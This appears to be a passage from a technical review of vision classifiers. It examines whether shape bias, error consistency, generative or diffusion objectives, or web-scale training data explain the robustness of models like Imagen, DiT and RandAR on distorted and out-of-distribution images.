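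Golpayegani and colleagues varied the training images more systematically. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, once for each of 39 ways of altering the images, such as shifting, darkening or distorting them. They tested the networks on the 17 model-vs-human datasets. As shape bias rose, accuracy usually rose on the five "style" datasets, which include sketches and silhouettes, and fell on the twelve with noise, blur and similar distortions. They show this with fitted curves and give no correlation coefficients.

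The alterations that helped most had no obvious connection with shape or texture. Darkening the images helped most, followed by warping them and shifting them sideways. Warping raised average accuracy from 38.9% to 43.0%, but almost all of the gain came from the distorted photographs, and accuracy on the style datasets rose by less than half a point. Warping also raised ordinary accuracy from 89.1% to 94.9%, so the network may simply have become better at everything. The ordinary accuracies are rough, however. All the ones listed in the study are multiples of 1/256, and the batch size was 256, which suggests that they come from a single batch of images.

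In both studies, models with a higher shape bias tend to do better on sketches and paintings but not on distorted photographs. Part of this agreement follows from the choice of test images, because both groups of artistic images include pictures whose texture researchers had replaced. Golpayegani and colleagues' style group also contains the cue-conflict images used to measure shape bias.

### Using both cues

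*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025) reports a much stronger link. Across 43 classifiers, cue-conflict shape bias had a rank correlation of 0.79 with robustness, measured as the share of accuracy kept under changes in contrast, noise, filtering and similar distortions. Unlike Gavrikov and Keuper's, these classifiers range from old convolutional networks to large models trained on captioned images. The larger and newer ones may score higher on both measures for unrelated reasons.

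Heinert and colleagues proposed an alternative that avoids conflicting cues. They make two versions of each photograph. For the shape version, they smooth colours along edges but not across them, which wipes out texture and keeps outlines. For the texture version, they divide the picture into 32 irregular cells and fill each with a random piece of the same photograph. If a classifier's accuracy is $Q_S$ on the shape version, $Q_T$ on the texture version and $Q_O$ on the original, its cue-decomposition robustness is

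$$R_{cd} = \frac{Q_S + Q_T}{2\,Q_O}$$

This score is high only if the classifier can use either shape or texture. Its rank correlation with robustness was 0.95. The correlation was 0.71 for a shape bias computed from the same two versions, which measures how much the classifier prefers shape over texture.

FLAVA, a model trained on images and text, has a cue-conflict shape bias of 53%, and a ResNet-101 has one of 18%, yet both keep about 67% of their accuracy under distortion. ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, keeps 78% with a shape bias of only 35%. It correctly classifies 84% of the shape versions and 97% of the texture versions.

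The 0.95 is not very surprising, because $R_{cd}$ is itself the accuracy kept on two kinds of altered image, which should predict the accuracy kept on others. In semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, preferring shape predicted robustness better than being able to use both cues. For image classification, though, these results are decent evidence that shape bias measures the wrong thing.

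### Problems with the cue-conflict images

In a cue-conflict image, the texture covers the whole picture, while the object fills only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested how this affects shape bias by editing the images and leaving an ordinary ResNet-50 unchanged. Replacing the textured background with white raised the model's shape bias from 21% to 66%. Also shrinking the object to half size raised it to 88%, about the same as ViT-22B's score on the original images.

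Wolff and Wolff's figures for the share of images the network named by either cue imply that shape answers rose from 14% of all images to 44% with a white background and 50% with smaller objects, so the change was not just a loss of texture answers. Shrinking the objects also removes fine detail, which makes the white background the cleaner test. That test suggests that much of the ResNet-50's texture bias comes from how the images were made. Imagen and Stable Diffusion still chose shape on the unedited images, so they do differ from a ResNet-50, but the size of the gap has no fixed meaning because the ResNet-50's bias changes with the images.

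A more basic objection, from Kim and colleagues, is that the cue-conflict images don't separate shape from texture. Style transfer is supposed to copy only the texture, but it sometimes copies recognisable outlines too. To check for this, they compared how well networks recognised each class from its texture in the cue-conflict images with how well they recognised it from silhouettes and edge drawings. The results were correlated, which they should not have been if the texture cue contained no shape. Accuracy on the shape cue was correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so the shape cue poorly represents an object's overall form.

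Shape is also easier to recognise than texture. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues, the participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42%. An observer with no preference, who recognised each cue independently at these rates and picked one at random whenever they recognised both, would have a shape bias of about 71%. The human benchmark of 96% is well above that, so people clearly do prefer shape, but it partly reflects textures that they couldn't identify.

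### A revised measure

Kim and colleagues built a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 images from 20 categories. Ten categories, such as hourglass and iPod, are easy to recognise by shape and appear as white contours on black. The other ten, such as strawberry and cheetah, are easy to recognise by texture and appear as shuffled patches from inside the object. People correctly named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

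A network ranks all 1,000 ImageNet classes for each image, and its score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct class, so second place earns 1/2. Shape sensitivity is the average score over the shape images, and texture sensitivity is calculated the same way. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two. Because the two sensitivities are measured separately, a network can no longer look better at shape just by getting worse at texture.

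This changes several conclusions:

- An ordinary ResNet-50 has a shape sensitivity of 0.563 and a texture sensitivity of 0.568, so it hardly prefers either, whereas its cue-conflict shape bias is 22%.
- One adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a cue-conflict shape bias of 74% but a shape sensitivity of only 0.43. It is worse than the ordinary network at recognising shapes.
- OpenCLIP shows a clear preference for shape in all three versions tested. Cue-conflict images showed a significant preference in just one.

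Kim and colleagues relate their scores to ordinary ImageNet accuracy, not to robustness. But 32 of their ResNet-50s also appear in Gavrikov and Keuper's tables, so we can match the two sets of results. The rank correlation with ImageNet-C accuracy is about 0.8 for shape sensitivity and about −0.5 for cue-conflict shape bias. The negative correlation is due in large part to the 12 adversarially trained networks in the set. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy also has a correlation of about 0.8 with ImageNet-C accuracy, so shape sensitivity may measure little beyond how good the network is overall.

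The new measure has weaknesses too. Kim and colleagues validated it partly by showing that training methods meant to encourage shape preference raised it, which assumes that those methods work. When they tried categories without a distinctive shape or texture, none of the four groups of training methods had a significant effect. Since the shapes and textures belong to different classes, the score also compares how well a network recognizes hourglasses with how well it recognizes strawberries.

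The study did not include a diffusion classifier. At Li and colleagues' speed of about 1,000 seconds per image, scoring all 6,000 images with Stable Diffusion would take about 69 days. A random tenth of the images would probably be enough to see whether Stable Diffusion's shape sensitivity is as unusual as its shape bias.

### How noisy is error consistency?

Error consistency avoids these problems because it compares a model's mistakes with people's, whatever cue caused them. Its weakness is statistical noise, the subject of work by Klein and colleagues (2025). For $n$ images, a rough standard error is

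$$SE(\kappa) \approx \frac{1}{1-c_{exp}}\sqrt{\frac{c_{obs}(1-c_{obs})}{n}}$$

Dividing by $1-c_{exp}$ magnifies the noise. In the earlier example, observed agreement was 0.80, chance agreement was 0.74 and $\kappa$ was 0.23. With 250 images, roughly the average for one condition of the model-vs-human benchmark, the standard error of $\kappa$ is 0.10, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.42. Results from a single condition are therefore almost no use for judging which of two good models is more human-like.

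Averaging over 46 such conditions shrinks the margin to about ±0.03 for one model and ±0.04 for the difference between two. The true margin could be smaller, because the models are tested on the same images and the scores average over several people, or larger, because some conditions have far fewer than 250 images. Imagen's lead over a ResNet-50 (0.31 against 0.21) and the improvement Wolff and colleagues got by blurring OpenCLIP's input (from 0.28 to 0.37) both exceed the estimated margin. Imagen's lead over CLIP with 80 prompts (0.31 against 0.28) and the gain from training a ResNet-50 on noise (from 0.21 to 0.24) could be chance.

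### Counting only accuracy

With shape bias set aside, Imagen and Stable Diffusion are still about as accurate as people on the benchmark, scoring 0.71 and 0.69 against 0.72 for the average person. They also keep most of their large lead over a standard ResNet-50, which scores 0.56.

Part of that lead comes from shape bias itself, though. One of the benchmark's 17 datasets consists of cue-conflict images, for which the shape counts as the right answer. Imagen names the shape in 84% of them and a ResNet-50 in about 14%. If all datasets count equally, this one accounts for about 4 points of Imagen's 15-point lead, and without it Imagen would lead by about 12. Parti is only 2 points ahead of the ResNet-50, and it would lose that lead if it named the shape in only about half of the cue-conflict images.

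Diffusion classifiers are not more robust than discriminative ones in general. ViT-L and ViT-22B are more accurate than Imagen, and DiT shows no clear advantage over ResNets on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Diffusion classifiers do resist adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10, but that resistance does not depend on shape bias.

Noise and low resolution don't appear to explain most of Imagen's 12 to 15 point lead over a ResNet-50, because training on noise barely changed a ResNet-50's accuracy and blurring OpenCLIP's input lowered its accuracy.

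## Do generative classifiers that do not denoise behave the same way?

If modeling $p(x \mid y)$ makes a classifier robust, generative classifiers that never learn to remove noise should be robust too. The two most direct tests of this gave conflicting results. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model Is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, found that two such classifiers lacked a diffusion classifier's advantage on sketches, and they credited that advantage to denoising. Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, built a classifier that does not denoise and is more robust than the diffusion classifier. Their comparison is better controlled, so denoising is probably not necessary for robustness. Modeling $p(x \mid y)$ is not enough to make a classifier robust, because several classifiers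 that do it are no more robust than an ordinary ResNet.

### Two ways to compute a likelihood

An autoregressive model treats an image as a sequence and predicts each item from the ones before it. A tokenizer, usually an autoencoder, first turns the picture into tokens by replacing the code for each patch with the nearest entry in a fixed list. For tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the chain rule of probability gives

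$$\log p(x \mid y) \approx \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}, y)$$

An autoregressive model generates an image one token at a time, but when it classifies an image it already has all the tokens, so it can compute their probabilities in a single pass per class. It needs no lower bound on the likelihood, although the result is the probability of the tokens rather than of the pixels. Language models work the same way, and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* uses one to classify text.

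Visual autoregressive modeling (VAR) predicts one whole grid of tokens at a time, starting with a single token for the entire picture and moving to finer grids. This order resembles the way a diffusion model works from coarse to fine. But VAR's five coarsest grids hold only 55 of its 680 tokens, so the finer grids supply 92% of the terms in the class score.

A normalizing flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns an image into a vector of the same size. To make it a classifier, one gives each class a Gaussian distribution in the space of these vectors, with its own centre $\mu_y$:

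$$\log p(x \mid y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(x) - \mu_y \rVert^2 + \log\lvert\det J(x)\rvert + \text{constant}$$

The term with $J$, the matrix of derivatives of $f$, corrects for how much the network stretches the space around $x$. This term is the same for every class, so the classifier picks the class with the nearest centre and needs only one pass through the network to compare all classes. The last layer of a ResNet makes the same kind of decision, and only the training is different.

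### Why early likelihood classifiers struggled

The first robust generative classifiers of this kind worked on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Schott and colleagues used variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and rebuild it, and their classifier resisted adversarial attacks better than discriminative networks did. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, 2019) accept this as proof that a generative classifier can be very robust. But when they trained flow classifiers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the robustness they saw on MNIST disappeared on CIFAR-10.

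Their explanation is that the class is a tiny part of the likelihood. The training loss splits into two parts:

$$-\log p(x, y) = -\log p(x) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

Ignoring the label and treating all $C$ classes as equally likely adds only $\log C$ to a model's loss, which is 3.3 bits for CIFAR-10. The flow needs about 3.47 bits for each of an image's 3,072 colour values, or about 10,700 bits in total, so the label accounts for about 0.03% of the loss. Training on likelihood therefore does very little to improve how well the model learns the classes. Trained on likelihood alone, the flow reached 56.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding a classification loss raised this to 83.2% and made the likelihood slightly worse.

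The model also failed to assign low probability to unrealistic photographs. Fetaya and colleagues tested this by blending pairs of images from different classes. Only 0.5% of the MNIST pairs passed as real images at every stage of the blend, compared with all of the CIFAR-10 pairs. The CIFAR-10 blends were on average slightly more probable under the model than real photographs. An attack designed to avoid producing images the model rates as improbable always succeeded on CIFAR-10 and never on MNIST.

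To find the cause, they put CIFAR-10 photographs behind the MNIST digits. The same pixels identified the digit, and the classifier still got 98% right, but blends of these images fooled it just as the CIFAR-10 blends had. This is good evidence that the robustness on plain MNIST depended on how simple the images were. They also proved that there can be no general guarantee, by constructing an example in which a model matches the true distribution almost perfectly, yet an attacker can fool it on about half of all inputs with small changes that don't make the input look less probable.

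Diffusion models face the same problem with the label, and the timestep weighting is one way around it. Sudakov and colleagues got 75.1% accuracy on ImageNet from DiT by weighting the error in the predicted noise equally at all noise levels, but 66.3% with the weights that the likelihood bound requires, even though those weights give a more faithful estimate of $p(x \mid y)$.

Researchers working on normalizing flows strengthened the classification loss instead. *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (2020) reports accuracy close to that of standard networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) extended the method to ImageNet in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, with $\beta$ controlling the weight of the classification loss. Accuracy rose from 67.3% at $\beta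 = 1$ to 76.3% at the highest setting, close to a ResNet-50's 77.4%, but the flow modeled the images steadily less accurately. These flows detected unusual inputs well, but the team found that the supposed advantage of generative classifiers under dataset shift did not hold on ImageNet.

Zimmermann and colleagues built score-based classifiers in 2021 that, according to Chen and colleagues, improved on earlier results on CIFAR-10. But score-based models are diffusion models described another way, so they can't show what happens without denoising.

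### The VAR comparison

Chen and colleagues compared a VAR classifier with IBINN (the ImageNet flow of Mackowiak and colleagues, at $\beta = 1$), DiT and seven discriminative networks. All the models were trained on ImageNet. To reduce computation, Chen and colleagues used 100 classes, with 50 ordinary test images per class and 10 per class from each shifted dataset.

The plain VAR classifier did not do very well, so they made three changes and called the result A-VARC+:

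- **Pruning** uses the coarsest grids to discard most classes quickly.
- **Likelihood smoothing** adds a little noise to the image's code, turns it into tokens again and combines the likelihoods of several such copies. It helps because the tokens are fragile. A change too small to see can alter 69% of them.
- **Contrastive fine-tuning** trains the model to raise an image's probability under the right label and lower it under wrong ones.

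The table gives accuracy in percent. The 25-sample version of DiT uses 25 noisy copies for every class. The full version starts the same way, then uses 250 for the five best classes.

| Classifier | ImageNet (100 classes) | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.4 | 79.1 | 41.2 | 43.8 | 26.0 | 3.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 90.0 | 81.3 | 40.9 | 46.1 | 30.6 | 5.1 |
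| ResNet-50 | 91.9 | 83.4 | 44.0 | 45.5 | 34.7 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 92.1 | 84.8 | 44.6 | 50.3 | 37.0 | 6.8 |
| ViT-L/32 | 91.9 | 83.9 | 51.3 | 55.2 | 30.4 | 14.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 93.2 | 86.0 | 49.4 | 49.7 | 34.0 | 18.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.2 | 86.9 | 52.5 | 52.0 | 36.3 | 21.7 |
| DiT, 25 samples | 86.3 | 75.8 | 33.1 | 51.6 | 22.7 | 13.7 |
| DiT, full | 90.3 | 80.6 | 38.3 | 53.7 | 29.4 | 16.2 |
| MeanFlow | 50.3 | 44.0 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 10.3 | 4.8 |
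| IBINN | 51.1 | 40.9 | 13.2 | 14.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| VAR, plain | 83.3 | 71.9 | 30.6 | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.3 |
| VAR, smoothing only | 88.3 | 77.1 | 33.6 | 40.4 | 24.8 | 11.0 |
| A-VARC+ | 89.3 | 79.3 | 33.1 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 10.0 |

On ImageNet-Sketch, DiT beats every discriminative model except ViT-L/32, and it scores almost 20 points higher than A-VARC+ and almost 40 higher than IBINN. With 1,000 sketches, each score has a margin of error of about ±3 points, so chance could explain DiT's small lead over ViT-B/16 but not its lead over A-VARC+.

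Comparing models with similar accuracy on ordinary images gives a rough measure of effective robustness. DiT is about as accurate as ResNet-34 on ordinary images. It is 8 points better on sketches and 11 points better on ImageNet-A, but slightly worse on the other three shifted datasets. The smoothed VAR classifier matches ResNet-18 on ordinary images and is worse on every shifted dataset except ImageNet-A, where its advantage is weak evidence of robustness because of how that dataset was built. Modeling $p(x \mid y)$ therefore doesn't give VAR any clear robustness.

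### Does denoising explain the difference?

Chen and colleagues conclude that DiT's advantage on sketches likely comes from training to denoise rather than from the generative objective itself. But A-VARC+ differs from DiT in other ways too. It works on a list of fragile tokens instead of continuous codes, it has a different architecture, and its fine-tuning is partly discriminative. Adding this fine-tuning to the smoothed classifier lowered accuracy on sketches from 40.4% to 36.0%. A-VARC+ gets 34.0% because it also prunes classes and uses fewer noisy copies. Without the fine-tuning, VAR would still be 13 points behind DiT.

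Chen and colleagues used the smallest of four VAR models. The largest generates much better images but classifies worse, with a plain accuracy of 65.0% on the 100 classes, against 83.3% for the smallest. They suggest that a better generator can predict the next tokens from the picture so far even when it has the wrong label, so the label has less influence. Fetaya and colleagues described the same weakness. VAR's results may therefore reflect poor use of the class label more than the absence of denoising.

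IBINN is even weaker evidence. Its reported 51.1% is hard to reconcile with the 67.3% that Mackowiak and colleagues measured at the same $\beta$, even though their model had the harder task of choosing among all 1,000 classes rather than 100. They also averaged over ten crops of each image, but that seems unlikely to account for a gap of 16 points. A mismatch in how the images were prepared is one possible reason. Whatever the cause, we can infer little about flows in general from IBINN's low scores on shifted images.

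MeanFlow's result fits the denoising explanation worst. Like diffusion models, to which it is related, MeanFlow learns from mixtures of images and noise, yet it got only 3.9% on sketches, less than IBINN. It may just be a bad classifier, since it got only about half of the ordinary images right. SiT, another model trained on such mixtures, is stronger evidence. In the tests by Sudakov and colleagues, it did about as well as ResNet-18, with 69.7% against 70.6% on the full ImageNet and 22.3% against 21.2% on sketches. SiT might do better with another timestep weighting, but training on noise evidently doesn't guarantee DiT's advantage.

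### An autoregressive classifier that beats DiT

Sudakov and colleagues suspected that the problem with earlier autoregressive classifiers was the fixed order in which they read the tokens. They used RandAR, a transformer that learns to predict tokens in any order because each prediction comes with the position of the next token. Their classifier draws $K$ random orders $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$, uses the same ones for every class, and averages the log-likelihoods:

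$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(x \mid \pi_k, y)$$

They compared it with DiT under close controls. Both are transformers of similar size, trained only on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. Both divide an image into 256 tokens, and neither has a text encoder. The table groups classifiers by their ordinary accuracy, again in percent. The noise and JPEG columns show accuracy on photographs with added noise or heavy compression.

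| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Noise | JPEG | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.6 | 33.1 | 21.2 | 19.5 | 50.4 | 1.2 |
| SiT-XL | 69.7 | 25.7 | 22.3 | 31.1 | 53.7 | 10.4 |
| A-VARC+ (large) | 71.7 | 27.7 | 17.5 | 16.1 | 39.1 | 7.2 |
| RandAR-L, fixed order | 70.1 | 35.1 | 30.1 | 47.6 | 58.8 | 17.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.7 | 39.3 | 27.8 | 39.1 | 61.8 | 4.7 |
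| DiT-L | 77.1 | 39.3 | 36.1 | 46.7 | 64.2 | 13.3 |
| RandAR-L, 20 orders | 78.0 | 46.3 | 40.6 | 58.9 | 68.7 | 14.5 |
| RandAR-L, 20 orders, no training noise | 76.9 | 46.9 | 40.9 | – | – | 14.6 |

With 20 orders, RandAR beats DiT on every dataset. At the larger XL size, its lead grows to about 13 points on ImageNet-R and 9 on sketches, though its ordinary accuracy is also 4 points higher at that size. RandAR doesn't beat every discriminative model. At the XL size, DINOv2, which learns without labels, gets 34.5% on ImageNet-A, while RandAR gets 23.3%.

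The main RandAR model saw some noise in training, because Sudakov and colleagues slightly altered the image codes before turning them into tokens. The last row shows that this noise does not explain RandAR's results on three of the shifted datasets. Without it, RandAR has almost the same ordinary accuracy as DiT and is still 8 points better on ImageNet-R and 5 on sketches. Sudakov and colleagues did not report the noise and JPEG tests for this version. The fixed-order version, which also appears to have been trained without added noise, gets 47.6% on noisy photographs, about the same as DiT.

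The first group in the table also shows that autoregressive classifiers can differ widely. A-VARC+ and the fixed-order RandAR have similar accuracy on ordinary images, but RandAR is 13 points better on sketches and 31 points better on noisy images. The tokenizer may be one cause. When Sudakov and colleagues trained RandAR with two different tokenizers, accuracy differed by 3 points on sketches and 4.5 points on ImageNet-A. No single model, including A-VARC+, can therefore represent all generative classifiers that do not denoise.

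Most of RandAR's robustness comes from averaging over orders when it classifies. With a single random order it gets 67.0% on ImageNet and 28.9% on sketches, slightly worse than the version trained on one fixed order. With 20 orders it gets 76.9% and 40.9%. In Sudakov and colleagues' examples, a single order puts most of the evidence for the class in a few parts of the object, while the average over 20 highlights the object's whole outline.

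Diffusion classifiers similarly average over many noisy copies of an image. The averaged score equals, in expectation, the likelihood bound of a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of removing noise. RandAR does not use Gaussian noise, but it does learn to restore incomplete images. Its tokens are most informative about the class when the model has received about 70 of the 256. After that, neighbouring tokens make the next one easy to predict under any label, just as a nearly clean image is easy to denoise under any prompt.

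So learning to restore damaged images could still matter, even if noise does not. But hiding tokens removes coarse and fine detail together, so the argument that noise hides texture first can't explain RandAR's results.

Masked models can also classify without random-order training. Jaini and colleagues tried Muse, a text-to-image model of this type, and got roughly chance accuracy even on undistorted images, probably because they compared Muse's restored pictures with the original. When Muse couldn't draw the object named by a label, it returned something close to the original, so that label was chosen. Sudakov and colleagues instead added up token likelihoods for MaskGIT, a similar model, and got 60.5% accuracy on ImageNet. A DiT of the same size got 65.4%, but MaskGIT was 2 to 4 points better on sketches and ImageNet-R.

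The averaging also makes the comparison with ResNets uneven, because ResNets classify each image only once. An ordinary vision transformer might gain some of the same robustness if it were trained on images with missing patches and averaged its predictions over 20 such versions of each test image. No one has tried this, so part of RandAR's lead over ResNets could come from averaging rather than from modeling $p(x \mid y)$.

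### Shape bias without denoising

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Sudakov and colleagues measured shape bias. The best evidence comes from Parti, the autoregressive model in the comparison by Jaini and colleagues. Parti has a shape bias of 92%, so a generative classifier can be strongly shape-biased without denoising, but Parti's OOD accuracy of 0.58 is well below that of the two diffusion models.

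The two diffusion models may be more accurate than Parti because they average over several passes rather than because they denoise. Parti reads each image once, in a fixed order, and RandAR lost about 11 points on ImageNet-R and sketches with a fixed order. It is also uncertain whether generative modeling produces Parti's shape bias, because Parti learned from a web-scale collection of captioned images and has a text encoder, and either could have raised that bias.

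Jaini and colleagues also tested two sizes of CapPa, a model that writes captions for images. Both had a higher shape bias than most discriminative models and a lower one than the three text-to-image classifiers. The researchers suggest that generative modeling may help, by an amount that depends on the objective and the data. But CapPa models the probability of a caption given an image, $p(y \mid x)$, so as an image classifier it is discriminative.

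CapPa's shape bias is thus better evidence for the influence of captions or web-scale data. CapPa trained on 9 billion image–text pairs, and Jaini and colleagues used a single prompt. CLIP also learned from captions but does not generate images, and its shape bias with one prompt is 80%, in the same range.

The energy-based models in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, which do not use captions, provide some evidence. Before classifying a test image, these models can alter it in small steps to make it more probable. When the generative part of training had little weight, the steps moved cue-conflict images towards the texture. When it had more weight, a few steps further strengthened the model's shape bias. The fully generative model gave erratic classifications because its classification layer had never been trained, so the trend doesn't show what purely generative training would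 do.

RandAR would be a good model for testing this. It was trained only on ImageNet, has no text encoder, and classifies up to 25 times faster than DiT, so scoring the cue-conflict images would take fairly little compute. A high shape bias would mean that a generative classifier needs neither Gaussian noise nor captions to classify by shape. A low shape bias would suggest that Parti's 92% comes mainly from its data or its text encoder.

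## How much comes from web-scale training data?

Web-scale training data could account for most of the accuracy of Imagen and Stable Diffusion on distorted images. A ResNet-50 trained on 940 million images scores 0.68 on the model-vs-human benchmark, compared with 0.56 for a standard ResNet-50, 0.69 for Stable Diffusion and 0.71 for Imagen. Diffusion classifiers trained only on ImageNet have no consistent advantage over discriminative classifiers trained on the same data. Training data explains error consistency less well. Its effect on shape bias is an open question because the main tests of ImageNet-only diffusion classifiers measured accuracy instead.

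### When is a test image out of distribution?

Whether an image is out of distribution depends on the training set. Geirhos and colleagues assembled the model-vs-human datasets to test networks trained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of ordinary photographs. Stable Diffusion was trained on a filtered part of LAION-5B, a collection of captioned images from the web, where sketches, paintings, silhouettes and black-and-white pictures are common. A pencil drawing of a dog is therefore a new kind of image for a standard ResNet-50, but probably not for Stable Diffusion.

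Web-scale training data affects results on some of the 17 datasets more than others. In a footnote, Geirhos and colleagues say that CLIP probably hadn't seen many cue-conflict images or eidolons (photographs scrambled by a program), but had probably seen more greyscale and low-contrast images than an ImageNet model. The same is presumably true of the image generators. If so, familiarity is a good explanation for their high accuracy on sketches, but a weaker one for Imagen's shape bias, which is measured entirely on cue-conflict images.

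Familiarity with a style can improve accuracy considerably. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen et al., 2025) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of ImageNet photographs and generated pictures, which showed ImageNet objects in bad weather or as paintings, cartoons, tattoos and plush toys. Accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and toys, rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell by 2 points. The network and its objective stayed the same. Most of the generated styles were chosen to match ImageNet-R, so the gain shows how much direct exposure to a test's styles can help. A web-trained model may have had such exposure without anyone planning it.

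Training data also affects what a diffusion classifier can recognise. Li and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion could not tell Birman cats from Ragdolls, two breeds that look very similar. Its accuracy was 45%, about the same as guessing. After they trained it further on 175 photographs of the two breeds, its accuracy rose to 85%.

### What more data does for an ordinary classifier

The benchmark study includes ResNet-50s trained on very different amounts of data. The one trained on 14 million images comes from the BiT-M project, and those trained on 940 million come from the SWSL project. The table also includes a larger SWSL network and the two diffusion classifiers that Jaini and colleagues tested.

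| Model | Training images | OOD accuracy | Error consistency with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 0.559 | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50 (BiT-M) | 14 million | 0.654 | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | 940 million | 0.677 | 0.211 |
| ResNeXt-101 (SWSL) | 940 million | 0.698 | 0.237 |
| Stable Diffusion | part of LAION-5B | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Imagen | about 860 million | 0.71 | 0.31 |

Training a ResNet-50 on 940 million images instead of the standard 1.3 million closes about 90% of its accuracy gap to Stable Diffusion and nearly 80% of its gap to Imagen. The larger SWSL network, trained on about as many images as Imagen, comes within about a point of Imagen's accuracy. Four-fifths of the ResNet-50's gain comes with the first 14 million images, so most of the gain doesn't require close to a billion.

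The comparison shows that a network can get most of the way to Imagen's accuracy without modeling $p(x \mid y)$. It is not a controlled test of data, because BiT-M and SWSL also differ in training procedure, and neither was trained on Imagen's images. A ViT-L trained only on ImageNet scores 0.706 in the study, so a huge dataset is not the only way to reach such a score.

Geirhos and colleagues also fitted a regression to all 52 of their models. Training on more data than ImageNet predicted higher OOD accuracy, with a p-value of about $5 \times 10^{-9}$, while being a transformer made no significant difference by itself. The p-value is too small, because many of the 52 models are different sizes of one design and the regression treats them as independent, but the effect of data is large enough that it would probably still appear in a more careful analysis.

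By contrast, error consistency (the table's last column) does not rise steadily with more data across the three ResNet-50s. Their values differ by at most 0.03, which could easily be chance. Noisy Student, a convolutional network that used 300 million images, has the highest OOD accuracy in the study (0.829) but an error consistency of only 0.169, partly because a model this accurate makes too few errors to share many with humans.

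These averages combine two groups of datasets with different results. On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs, the more accurate models also made more human-like errors, and conventional networks improved on both measures when trained on more data. On the other twelve datasets, the more robust models did not make more human-like errors. So data may well explain some human-like errors on the first group, where shape matters most, but not on the benchmark as a whole.

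Training data also strongly affects which images a network gets wrong. Geirhos and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with VGG-16, which has a quite different architecture but was also trained on ImageNet. Their error consistency was 0.59 on cue-conflict images and 0.74 on sketches. It was only 0.27 and 0.44 between the ResNet-50 and another ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted as paintings. On silhouettes, though, the two comparisons gave almost the same result (0.71 and 0.67).

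Jaini and colleagues also compared the errors of all their models on cue-conflict images. The discriminative models made errors similar to one another's, while the generative models made errors similar to people's. They present this as a clear division between two kinds of model, but a difference in training data could produce the same two groups. Nearly all of the discriminative models had trained on ImageNet at some stage, while the generative models had learned from captioned web images.

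### Which property of the data matters?

Researchers had already faced this problem with CLIP, which differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, as Imagen does. A typical ImageNet classifier loses about 12 points of accuracy on the newer photographs of ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6. CLIP is also unusually robust on sketches, artistic renditions and ObjectNet, a set of household objects in odd positions.

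*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kinds of images, the captions, the prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains the model to match each image with its own caption. The paper measured effective robustness throughout, which excludes gains that come simply from being a better classifier.

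Their first experiment tested whether training on captions explains CLIP's robustness. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, and the researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They trained a ResNet-50 version of CLIP on these images with that text, and the same image network on the same images with ordinary class labels. On most of the shifted test sets, both types of model followed the same line relating shifted accuracy to ordinary accuracy. Neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP, so training on captions did not explain it. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

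These models were poor classifiers, which weakens the evidence. The best caption-trained model got 31.5% on ImageNet and only 2.7% on sketches, so a difference in robustness would be hard to detect.

The second experiment avoids some of this weakness by starting from data on which CLIP is known to become more robust. YFCC-15M contains about 15 million captioned Flickr images. Fang and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on the images alone with SimCLR, then trained it as an ordinary classifier. They labelled 1.7 million of the images, or 11% of the collection, by searching the captions for ImageNet class names. This classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted datasets. CLIP, trained on all the images and captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness, and both had more than models trained on ImageNet.

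The remaining explanations also found little support. In over a hundred experiments with prompts, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, and the rise matched what mixing in random guesses would produce. Contrastive training on ImageNet gave little or no effective robustness. Earlier studies had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but doesn't change its effective robustness, which is evidence against the number of images as a cause. Fang and colleagues conclude that effective robustness comes almost entirely from the kinds of images in the training set.

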